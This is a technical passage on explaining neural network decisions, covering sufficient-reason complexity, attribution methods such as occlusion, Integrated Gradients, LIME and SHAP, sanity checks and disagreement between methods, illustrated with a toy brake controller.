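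Bassan and colleagues asked how hard it is to determine whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists, for one input or for all. They measure difficulty by how fast the worst-case computing time grows as models get larger and have more features, so a particular network may be much easier. They assume that each feature has only two possible values, although many of their results also hold for continuous features.

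| Model | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network with ReLUs | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

The running time of a polynomial-time algorithm grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes the algorithm feasible to run. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but ruling out all counterexamples may take an extremely long time. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are probably harder than both, because even checking a proposed solution can require solving a coNP problem.

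The smallest sufficient reason for one decision is easier to find than the global one in a linear model, but harder to find in a tree or a neural network. A linear model adds up weighted inputs, so each feature's contribution is easy to calculate for a given input. This shortcut doesn't work over all inputs, because the contributions vary. In trees and networks, a single decision is harder to explain because there can be many more candidate reasons. Bassan and colleagues call a sufficient reason minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. With n features, a single decision can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n minimal sufficient reasons, and an algorithm may have to search through them for the smallest. Over all inputs there is exactly one, which an algorithm can find by starting with all features and testing each for removal, in any order.

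For a network, this takes about one run of a verification program per input feature, and each run may be slow. The difference matters little for ACAS Xu, whose five inputs allow only 32 sets of features, but it matters a lot for a camera image with thousands of pixels.

Whether local explanations are easier or harder to compute than global ones depends on the question. A feature is necessary for a decision if every sufficient reason contains it. Testing this at one input only requires changing that feature and checking whether the decision flips, but testing whether the feature is necessary at every input is coNP-complete for neural networks. Counting the share of inputs that keep the same decision is equally hard for one input and for all inputs in each of the three types of model.

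Bassan and colleagues also found a valid way to combine explanations of single decisions. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can flip a decision. Every global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every input. In the brake network, changing b alone flips the decision at (0, 1), and changing a alone flips it at (1, 0). These two cases prove that a global sufficient reason must contain both sensors, which averaging them could not have shown.

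But the global answer is often not very informative. As Bassan, Huang and Katz note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), the single minimal set includes every feature that is necessary for at least one input, which is often nearly all of them. They therefore relax the definition. The local score of a set S is the probability that the decision stays the same when the features in S are fixed and the others are drawn at random. The global score is the average of the local scores over all inputs. If the brake network's four cases are equally likely, sensor a has a local score of 1 when it reads 1 and 0.5 when it reads 0, so its global score is 0.75. The average again hides an important difference, because when a reads 0, the network is equally likely to brake or not.

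The local score can also fall when a feature is added. At (0, 1) the car brakes. With nothing fixed, three of the four cases give the same decision, but with feature a fixed at 0, only one of two does. An algorithm that removes features one at a time can therefore stop too early and miss a smaller explanation. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the global score never falls when a feature is added. As a result, on a fixed dataset, an algorithm can find a minimal global explanation in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, while the local version remains NP-hard for neural networks.

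Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, warn that when a problem has many features, a dataset covers a negligible part of the input space, so an explanation fitted to it may miss how features interact elsewhere. Their algorithm chooses inputs on which to query the network. With high probability, it finds a set of at most k features whose global score is close to the best possible. The guarantee requires features that take a limited number of values and vary independently. Independence is a strong assumption for driving, where rain and wet roads go together.

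Accepting less than certainty can make explanations of single decisions much shorter too. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) reports that a slightly weaker guarantee allowed much simpler explanations in a test on 50 images of handwritten digits. Simpler explanations help because people can keep only about four or five interacting variables in mind, according to psychological research that Koriche and Bounia cite. For a safety argument, somebody also has to examine the cases in which the weaker guarantee fails.

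### Reading a group's pattern into one case

People also reason in the opposite direction, from a group to one of its members. This is valid if the claim is true of every member. For example, the proof by Katz and colleagues guarantees the advisory for any intruder within its bounds. An average or a frequency gives no such guarantee. Treating either as a fact about an individual is the ecological fallacy. In the height example, the average slope of zero would lead a pilot at h = +200 to believe that climbing makes no difference, even though every foot of climb adds a foot of separation.

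Koriche and Bounia describe a program that refuses a loan to an applicant whose debts are low but whose income is below the threshold. Across all applicants, the program's decisions depend on the combination of income and debt. If the bank told the applicant only this, she might pay off her remaining debts and reapply, and the program would probably refuse her again because her income had not changed.

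An accident investigator can also mistake the usual cause of a group of decisions for the cause of one decision. Suppose shadows caused 90% of a car's needless braking in tests. If needless braking later leads to a crash, it is sensible to suspect a shadow first, but the investigator still has to rerun the network on the recorded images and check whether removing the shadow changes the decision. Operators can similarly misread an overall fault rate as the chance that one advisory is wrong. Even if tests over 3,000 encounters put an upper limit of 0.1% on the fault rate, a pilot can't be 99.9% confident in the advisory on the display. If the intruder is coming from behind, and only 60 of the test encounters were of that kind, the tests alone rule out only fault rates above about 5% for such encounters.

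## How is a single decision explained?

Suppose both sensors of the toy brake controller read 1, so the output is y = min(1, a + b) = 1 and the car brakes. The usual explanation is an attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for its share of the output. In this case, some attribution methods give each sensor 0 and others give each 0.5. Other methods describe a changed input for which the car would not have braked, or show similar examples from the training data. Researchers published most of these methods between 2013 and 2017, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still build on them.

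Many of the methods compare the input with a baseline, an input with nothing to react to. For the brake controller, the natural baseline is (0, 0), where nothing is ahead and y = 0.

### Occlusion

The simplest method is to cover part of the input and watch the output. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square, which they slid across photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They wanted to know whether a classifier was recognising an object by its own appearance or by its surroundings. The importance of a region R is the drop in output when something neutral replaces it:

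importance of R = f(x) − f(x with R replaced).

The network runs once for each position of the square. If an image is 224 pixels wide and high, and a square 16 pixels wide moves 8 pixels at a time, there are 27 positions in each direction, so the network runs 729 times.

Cima and colleagues show the method on a photograph of a helicopter, covering one patch at a time with a rectangle in the image's mean colour. In the examples they print, the network's probability for "helicopter" stayed between 0.91 and 1.00, so covering any one of those patches did not change the decision.

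In the brake network at (1, 1), replacing a with 0 gives y = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. The output does not drop, so occlusion gives sensor a a score of 1 − 1 = 0, and sensor b also scores 0. Yet replacing both readings lowers y to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses nearly the same network to show that occlusion can underestimate a feature once the output has reached its maximum. Covering two regions at a time would reveal the problem, but with 729 positions there are 265,356 pairs to test.

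### Gradient saliency

The gradient consists of the slopes of the output with respect to each input feature. Near an input x₀, these slopes describe the network as a weighted sum:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x₀.

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give all the slopes. Training uses the same procedure, but calculates slopes for the weights and keeps the input fixed. Colouring each pixel by the size of its slope produces a saliency map, which takes two passes instead of the 729 that occlusion needs.

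At (0.2, 0.1) both slopes of the brake network are 1, so raising either reading by 0.05 raises y by 0.05. At (1, 1) the ReLU gives zero and still does if a reading changes slightly, so both slopes are 0. A small sensor error in either reading therefore won't affect the braking, but the zero slopes don't explain why the car braked. A common variant called gradient × input multiplies each slope by its reading to account for the strength of the signal, but it also gives 0 here.

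Slopes also jump at the network's kinks. The output's slope with respect to each sensor is 1 at (0.5, 0.49) and 0 at (0.5, 0.51). These two inputs could come from successive moments of the same drive, and their outputs are nearly the same, but the first saliency map highlights both sensors and the second highlights neither.

### Grad-CAM

Networks that process camera images are often convolutional, which means that their layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. In the last convolutional layer, filters tend to respond to things like parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore calculate slopes at that layer instead of at the pixels. For a class c with score yᶜ, the weight of feature map Aᵏ is its average slope over all Z cells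 of the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

The explanation is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose a helicopter detector has one filter for rotor shapes, with weight 0.8, and one for clouds, with weight −0.3. A cell with a rotor response of 2 and a cloud response of 1 gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 and is highlighted. A cell with only a cloud response of 2 gets −0.3 × 2 = −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0.

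Computing the map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map closely resembled an occlusion map but took a small fraction of the computation. It also highlighted different regions for "cat" and "dog", whereas maps of pixel slopes often look nearly the same for every class. However, its resolution is low. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. A distant aircraft could fit inside one cell. Setting negative values to zero also hides evidence against a class, so an engineer who wants to know why a detector missed a pedestrian should also look at the map for whatever the detector reported instead.

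### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with flat regions by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

A feature's attribution is the change in the feature multiplied by the output's average slope with respect to that feature along a straight line. For the brake network, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At a fraction t of the way along it, both sensors read t and the output is y = min(1, 2t). The slope with respect to each sensor is 1 until t reaches 0.5, where the output reaches its maximum, and 0 from then on. The average slope is 0.5 and each reading changes by 1, so each sensor gets an attribution of 0.5.

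The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the output at (1, 1) and the output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any input and baseline. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, each taking one gradient calculation, and completeness can be used to check whether there are enough steps. With 10 steps, each brake sensor gets only 0.4 (taking the slope at the kink as zero, as software usually does), and the total of 0.8 shows that more steps are needed. With 100 steps, each sensor gets 0.49 and the total is 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, although a translation network needed up to 1,000.

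Completeness does not help with choosing the baseline. If an engineer chose (0.5, 0.5), the output would be 1 all along the line and both sensors would get an attribution of 0. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture, because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that is black in the photograph always gets an attribution of zero, however much the network relied on it. This would be a serious gap when explaining a network that detects dark aircraft against a bright sky.

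The straight-line path is also a choice, which Sundararajan and colleagues defend by arguing that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four replacements that rest on different conditions.

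Sundararajan and colleagues also tried the method on a network, built by Gulshan and colleagues, that grades the severity of diabetic damage to the retina from photographs of the eye. In the photograph they show, the attributions were concentrated on a few small spots that matched visible lesions. The edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, so the network seemed to respond mainly to the boundaries. A specialist who is unsure about a borderline grade could use such a map to check whether the network has responded to real lesions or to something else, such as a reflection. This map revealed no fault, but one photograph is not enough to establish that the network responds to lesions in other patients.

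The method exposed a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about bonds.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

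Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and distributes it backwards through the network. Each node passes its relevance on to the nodes that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In its basic form the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the value of node i multiplied by the weight that leads from it to node j, and the sum over k includes node j's bias. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases absorb. One backward pass produces a number for every pixel. Researchers can then sort the resulting heatmaps of thousands of images into clusters, to find out whether a network uses different cues for different groups.

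Shrikumar and colleagues report that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient × input up to a scaling factor. So in the brake network at (1, 1), LRP assigns both sensors a relevance of 0. Because the hidden node has a value of 0, all the relevance goes to the constant 1 that the output node adds.

DeepLIFT also works backwards through the network, but it compares each node's value with its value on a reference input. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1. Each sensor accounts for half of that fall, so DeepLIFT credits each with 0.5, half of the resulting rise in y. For photographs, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) suggests using the background colour or a blurred version of the picture as the reference.

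Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that return the same output on every input. This objection matters to an engineer who wants to explain how a controller behaves, because two controllers that behave identically should have identical explanations. It matters little to an engineer who wants to know how one particular network computes its output.

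### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, need no access to the inside of the network. Their method, LIME, fits a simple surrogate model g to the network f around one input x:

ξ(x) = argmin over g of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

L measures how far g is from the network near x, and Ω measures how complex g is, for example by counting the features it uses. Minimising the sum gives an explanation that is fairly accurate nearby and short enough to read. For an image, LIME works as follows:

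1. Divide the image into super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Grey out a random selection of patches, run the network on the result, and repeat this many times.
3. Give each altered image z a weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Choose a small number of patches, such as ten, and fit a weighted sum of them to the network's outputs by minimising Σ πₓ(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

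Each patch's coefficient is its attribution. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network, which would have been too slow for a pilot or driver.

Suppose that "greying out" a sensor in the brake network means setting it to 0, and that all four combinations appear equally often in the sample. If an input with one sensor off has weight p, the input with both off has weight p², and the least-squares fit gives each sensor a coefficient of p/(1 + p). In a very wide neighbourhood, p is close to 1 and each sensor gets almost 0.5. In a narrow one with p = 0.1, each gets about 0.09. Depending on σ, LIME can therefore return nearly any value between 0, which occlusion gives, and 0.5, which Integrated Gradients gives. Poyiadzi and colleagues found the same kind of dependence when they varied the radius around an input.

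LIME's best-known successes are cases in which it showed that a classifier had made a decision for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanation of one message showed that the decision relied on words like "Posting", which were unrelated to either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Cima and colleagues describe a similar case in which an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf and LIME highlighted the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. An explanation that listed the ID number would make this problem immediately obvious.

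LIME also has limitations because it explains a decision using a weighted sum over image patches. If a network labels photographs as "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no selection of patches can represent that reason. If the network is highly nonlinear even near x, a weighted sum will fit it badly. Engineers can measure the fit on the sampled images and report it with the explanation.

### Shapley values and SHAP

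Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint cost or profit among the players. In an explanation, the features are the players and the output is the amount divided. If the features are switched on one at a time, each gets credit for the change in output when it is switched on. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

The brake network has two orders. If sensor a goes first, y rises from 0 to 1 and a gets all the credit, while b adds nothing. If b goes first, b gets everything. Each sensor's average is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. For n features, the formula is

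φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are on.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree at (1, 1) because both treat the two sensors alike and both divide up the full difference of 1. At (1, 0.5), where the sensors differ, the methods part ways:

| Method, at a = 1 and b = 0.5 | Sensor a | Sensor b |
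|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2ⁿ sets, which is feasible for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network but not for the pixels of a camera image. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of ways to approximate Shapley values. One of them, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's procedure with different weights. A sample with s of n features on gets the weight (n − 1)/[C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the fitted sum must equal the network's output in those two cases. LIME has no such constraint, and with equal weights its fitted sum for the brake network is 1.25 at (1, 1),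 although the true output is 1. Kernel SHAP's constraint makes the two coefficients add up to 1, and the fit gives each sensor 0.5.

The formula leaves open what it means to switch a feature off. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), there are three popular options:

- replace the feature with a fixed baseline value,
- average over the values it takes in the data, regardless of the other features (the marginal version), or
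- average over the values it takes in the data when the known features have their present values (the conditional version).

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) also lists a version that accounts for causal effects, so switching on "rain" would also make the road wet. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that these choices can produce very different results, so two engineers who both report "SHAP values" may have calculated different things.

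Suppose a brake controller uses only sensor a, so that y = a, and that in the recorded data both sensors always agree and read 1 half of the time, which makes the average output 0.5. At (1, 1), the conditional version gives each sensor 0.25. Sensor b gets credit although the controller ignores it, because someone who knows that b reads 1 can infer that a does too. With the baseline (0, 0), a gets 1 and b gets 0. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model that predicts the progress of diabetes from ten features. Seven of the features had no influence on the model, but the conditional version gave them nonzero attributions.

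*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) nevertheless describes the conditional version as standard in Shapley-based explanation. The conditional version never evaluates the network on impossible inputs, whereas a fixed baseline can combine the distance of one encounter with the angle of another, or half of a photograph with half of a black image. The network may behave oddly on inputs unlike any in its training. But the conditional version needs the distribution of each set of features given the others, which is usually unknown and has to come from another model. The baseline version seems better for a safety engineer who wants to know which sensors the controller uses, because it always assigns zero to a feature the network ignores.

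### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a changed input, as close as possible to the original, for which the network decides differently. Finding one means solving

minimise d(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x),

where d is a measure of distance.

For the brake controller at (1, 1), a counterfactual must bring a + b below the braking threshold of 0.5. Lowering one reading alone is not enough. The nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance is just below (0.25, 0.25). If distance means the total change in both readings, several counterfactuals are equally near, such as one just below (0, 0.5), but all of them lower both readings by at least 0.5.

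The measure of distance matters even more when features have different units. An ACAS Xu network takes distance in feet and angle in radians. Without rescaling, moving the intruder by 4 feet would count as a bigger change than moving it from directly ahead to directly behind, which is only 3.14 radians. A search would then propose absurdly large changes in angle. Images pose a different problem. McDermid and colleagues point out that noise too faint for people to see can change some image classifiers' answers. The nearest counterfactual may therefore look exactly like the original, so engineers have to restrict the search to meaningful changes, such as removing a shadow.

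The amount of computation needed depends on the search. Finding a changed input that flips the decision may take only a few runs, while showing that no closer one exists requires a proof. The result explains why the network made one decision instead of another. McDermid and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer explanations of this form, accompanied by a cause.

### Training examples and prototypes

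All the methods so far explain a decision using the features of the input. A decision can also be explained using the training data, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) treats attribution to training samples as a separate topic.

The simplest version finds the nearest training examples. Engineers run the network on the whole training set and store the values in one of its last hidden layers. To explain the decision on a new input, they run the network once on that input and retrieve the training examples whose stored values are closest to the new ones. For the traffic cone that a network mistook for a helicopter, this search might have immediately found the pictures of R66 helicopters. For ACAS Xu, the natural neighbours are the surrounding grid points of the original table. If the table gives a right turn at all of them and the network outputs a left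 turn, there is reason to suspect an error.

However, a training example may be similar to the new input without having influenced the decision, because the network could have learned the same thing from many others. To measure an example's influence, engineers would have to remove it, retrain the network and compare the outputs. Doing this for millions of examples is impractical, so influence methods approximate the result.

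During training, prototype networks learn a set of typical cases, called prototypes, and they classify a new input by its similarity to them. People can inspect the prototypes, but Cima and colleagues caution that a neural network still computes the similarity, so nobody can follow that step by hand.

### Matching the method to the question

At (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the main results for the brake network are:

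| Method | Sensor a | Sensor b | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Would a slightly different reading have changed the output? |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | Would the output have been lower if this sensor alone had read 0? |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much did each sensor add to the output if both rose from 0 together? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much did each add if they switched on one after the other, averaged over both orders? |
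| Nearest counterfactual | below 0.25 | below 0.25 | What is the smallest change that would have kept the car from braking? |

All of these results are correct. The first two concern changes to one sensor while the other still reads 1, and no such change affects the output. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide credit between the sensors for the whole rise from no braking signal to a full one, because nothing else changed.

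Suppose the road was empty, both sensors gave false readings, and another car hit this one from behind when it braked. An investigator asks what would have prevented the braking. The zeros from occlusion mean that repairing either sensor alone would not have helped. An investigator who took them to mean that the sensors were irrelevant would miss the cause of the crash. The counterfactual answers the question directly, since it shows that both readings had to be lower. For an insurer who must divide the cost between the two sensors' manufacturers, Shapley values would be a natural choice, since they originated as a way to divide costs.

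A remote pilot who receives a strong right advisory first asks what the network reacted to, so they can check it against another display. Answering this requires an attribution relative to an empty sky. A gradient of zero would not identify what the network reacted to, but it would indicate that a small sensor error is unlikely to change the advice.

The engineer who designs the pilot's display must also decide which output to explain. For ACAS Xu, an attribution of the "strong right" score alone could highlight features that raise all five scores equally. Attributing the difference between the "strong right" and "clear of conflict" scores cancels those features' contributions and shows why the network advised a turn rather than reporting no conflict. With Integrated Gradients or baseline Shapley values, the engineer can compute this by subtracting one score's attributions from the other's.

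## Are explanations of single decisions true to the network?

A reader can check whether an explanation of the brake network is faithful because the network's formula fits on one line. For a camera network with millions of weights, there is no known correct attribution to compare against, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires attribution scores to predict what happens when someone changes the input. The second, validity, requires the changed inputs to be of a kind that the network was trained on. According to the paper, gradients fail the first condition because they describe the effect of tiny changes, while people usually have larger ones in mind. Methods that replace features with a baseline fail the second because the network may never have been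 trained on such inputs.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change if that learning is removed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two ways. The first test replaces an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the map at each stage with the original. One measure used is rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it fits more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

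| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Changed substantially in both tests |
| Guided backpropagation | Stayed the same with random weights, and still highlighted most of a handwritten digit after training on shuffled labels |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Stayed the same with random weights |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Kept the outline of the object, but the signs changed |

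Guided backpropagation is a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative slopes at every ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. Both produce sharp, convincing pictures, but Adebayo and colleagues got similar ones from an edge detector, which marks sudden changes in brightness without using a neural network.

Integrated Gradients keeps the outline of the input because it always gives zero to pixels that match the baseline. With a black baseline, its map of a white digit on a black background therefore traces the digit even for a random network. When the signs of the attributions were included, the rank correlation between the original and randomized networks' maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. An engineer who looks only at the size of the attributions could miss this change.

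Later work found problems with the tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map may highlight the digit whether the network is trained or random. They made pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and its maps for a random network looked different from both. Their evidence is mainly example maps, but it shows that a method can fail the original test because of the task.

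*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two further problems with the randomisation test. First, a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it has nothing in common with any other map. Second, a faithful map should stay partly unchanged when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, so the map should give the grass a score near zero both before and after randomisation. In the paper's occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients, which nearly reverses the ranking from the randomisation test.

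Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits one of the original similarity measures because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, which automated cars must do with their cameras.

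A recent example shows how hard the results are to read. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies the test to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves:

| Randomised layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Output layer and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The numbers are rank correlations with the original map. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, produced much the same map after the top layers were randomized, but the correlation fell to 0.26 when the whole network was randomized. *FedXCrop* concludes that the structure of the image determines much of the map, regardless of what the network has learned. If so, the correlation should have stayed high even for the fully random network, so the argument about unchanged lower layers seems to fit these numbers better.

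*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls checks like this test necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same decision and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The data scientists considered two explanations contradictory if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Nearly all ignored differences in the numbers themselves, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

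Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures and compared six methods. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

- On news articles, where the features are words, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- On COMPAS data, which describe each defendant by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite order (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants.
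- On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which super-pixels mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Feature agreement was somewhat higher on the COMPAS data, but that measure can be misleading when there are few features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and two random sets of five would share 71% of their features on average.

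Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement between Kernel SHAP and another method, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time, while they chose gradient × input only 7% of the time. They most often chose a method because it had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%) or because its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Relying on intuition is worrying for safety, because an explanation that exposes a fault will often look wrong. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or offered no way to decide, but this figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work.

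Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things, as occlusion and Shapley values do for the brake network. Agreement is also weak evidence that the methods are right. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that methods that satisfy the usual axioms, such as completeness, tend to produce similar attributions. Two such methods can agree because they share assumptions.

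One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to change the network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This spares users a confusing choice between conflicting explanations, but someone still has to check whether the explanation the methods agree on is faithful to the network.

Explanations can also differ between two networks trained for the same job. Suppose two sensors always agree in the training data. One network may learn to use only the first sensor and another only the second, and both will be equally accurate on those data. A faithful ranking of the sensors by importance must put a different one first for each network, so retraining can change the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a general proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, complete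 and stable under retraining at once. An explanation of one network is therefore not evidence about its retrained successor, even if their test scores are identical.

### How a network can hide its reasons

LIME and Kernel SHAP explain a decision by running the network on altered copies of the input. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that these copies often look so different from real data that a program can learn to recognise them. A dishonest developer can therefore combine two classifiers:

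e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the biased classifier that makes the actual decisions, and ψ is a harmless one that handles the explanation method's queries. For the COMPAS data, Slack and colleagues chose an f that predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. Their ψ used only a made-up feature unrelated to race. In one example, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and its coefficient for the made-up feature from 0 to 0.42.

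They repeated this on data about crime in US communities, where f again used race, and on German credit data, where it used gender. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack, using one harmless feature, removed the sensitive feature from first place:

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% |

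The combined classifiers that fooled LIME made the same decisions as f on every test case. Those that fooled SHAP matched f on only 75 to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset, because they sometimes misclassified real people as altered copies. SHAP was also harder to fool when ψ used two features. The attack requires a good detector of altered inputs. A classifier designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Work on defences continues, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

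An auditor with real records could expose this classifier without any explanation method, by counting its decisions by race. The count would show that it rated every African-American defendant, and nobody else, as high-risk. The attack can change the classifier's decisions on artificial inputs, but changing them on real inputs would remove the bias.

The same weakness can also matter when nobody intends to deceive. If LIME queries a driving network with half-grey images that were not in its training data, the explanation may describe behaviour that never occurs on the road.

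### What an attribution cannot reveal

People often read a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Two made-up brake controllers, each with one sensor, show why this is unsafe. The first returns the sensor reading. The second's output rises in a straight line to 1 at a reading of 0.6, then falls.

| Reading | First controller | Second controller |
|---|---|---|
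| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

When the sensor reads 0.8 and the baseline is 0, any complete method gives the sensor an attribution of 0.8 for both controllers, because the attribution must account for the entire difference in output from the baseline. But a slightly higher reading makes the first controller brake harder and the second brake less.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear means that if a network just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Suppose someone wants to use an attribution to distinguish between two ways the network might behave near an input, such as "the output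 rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present. For any rule based on the attribution, the worst-case values satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

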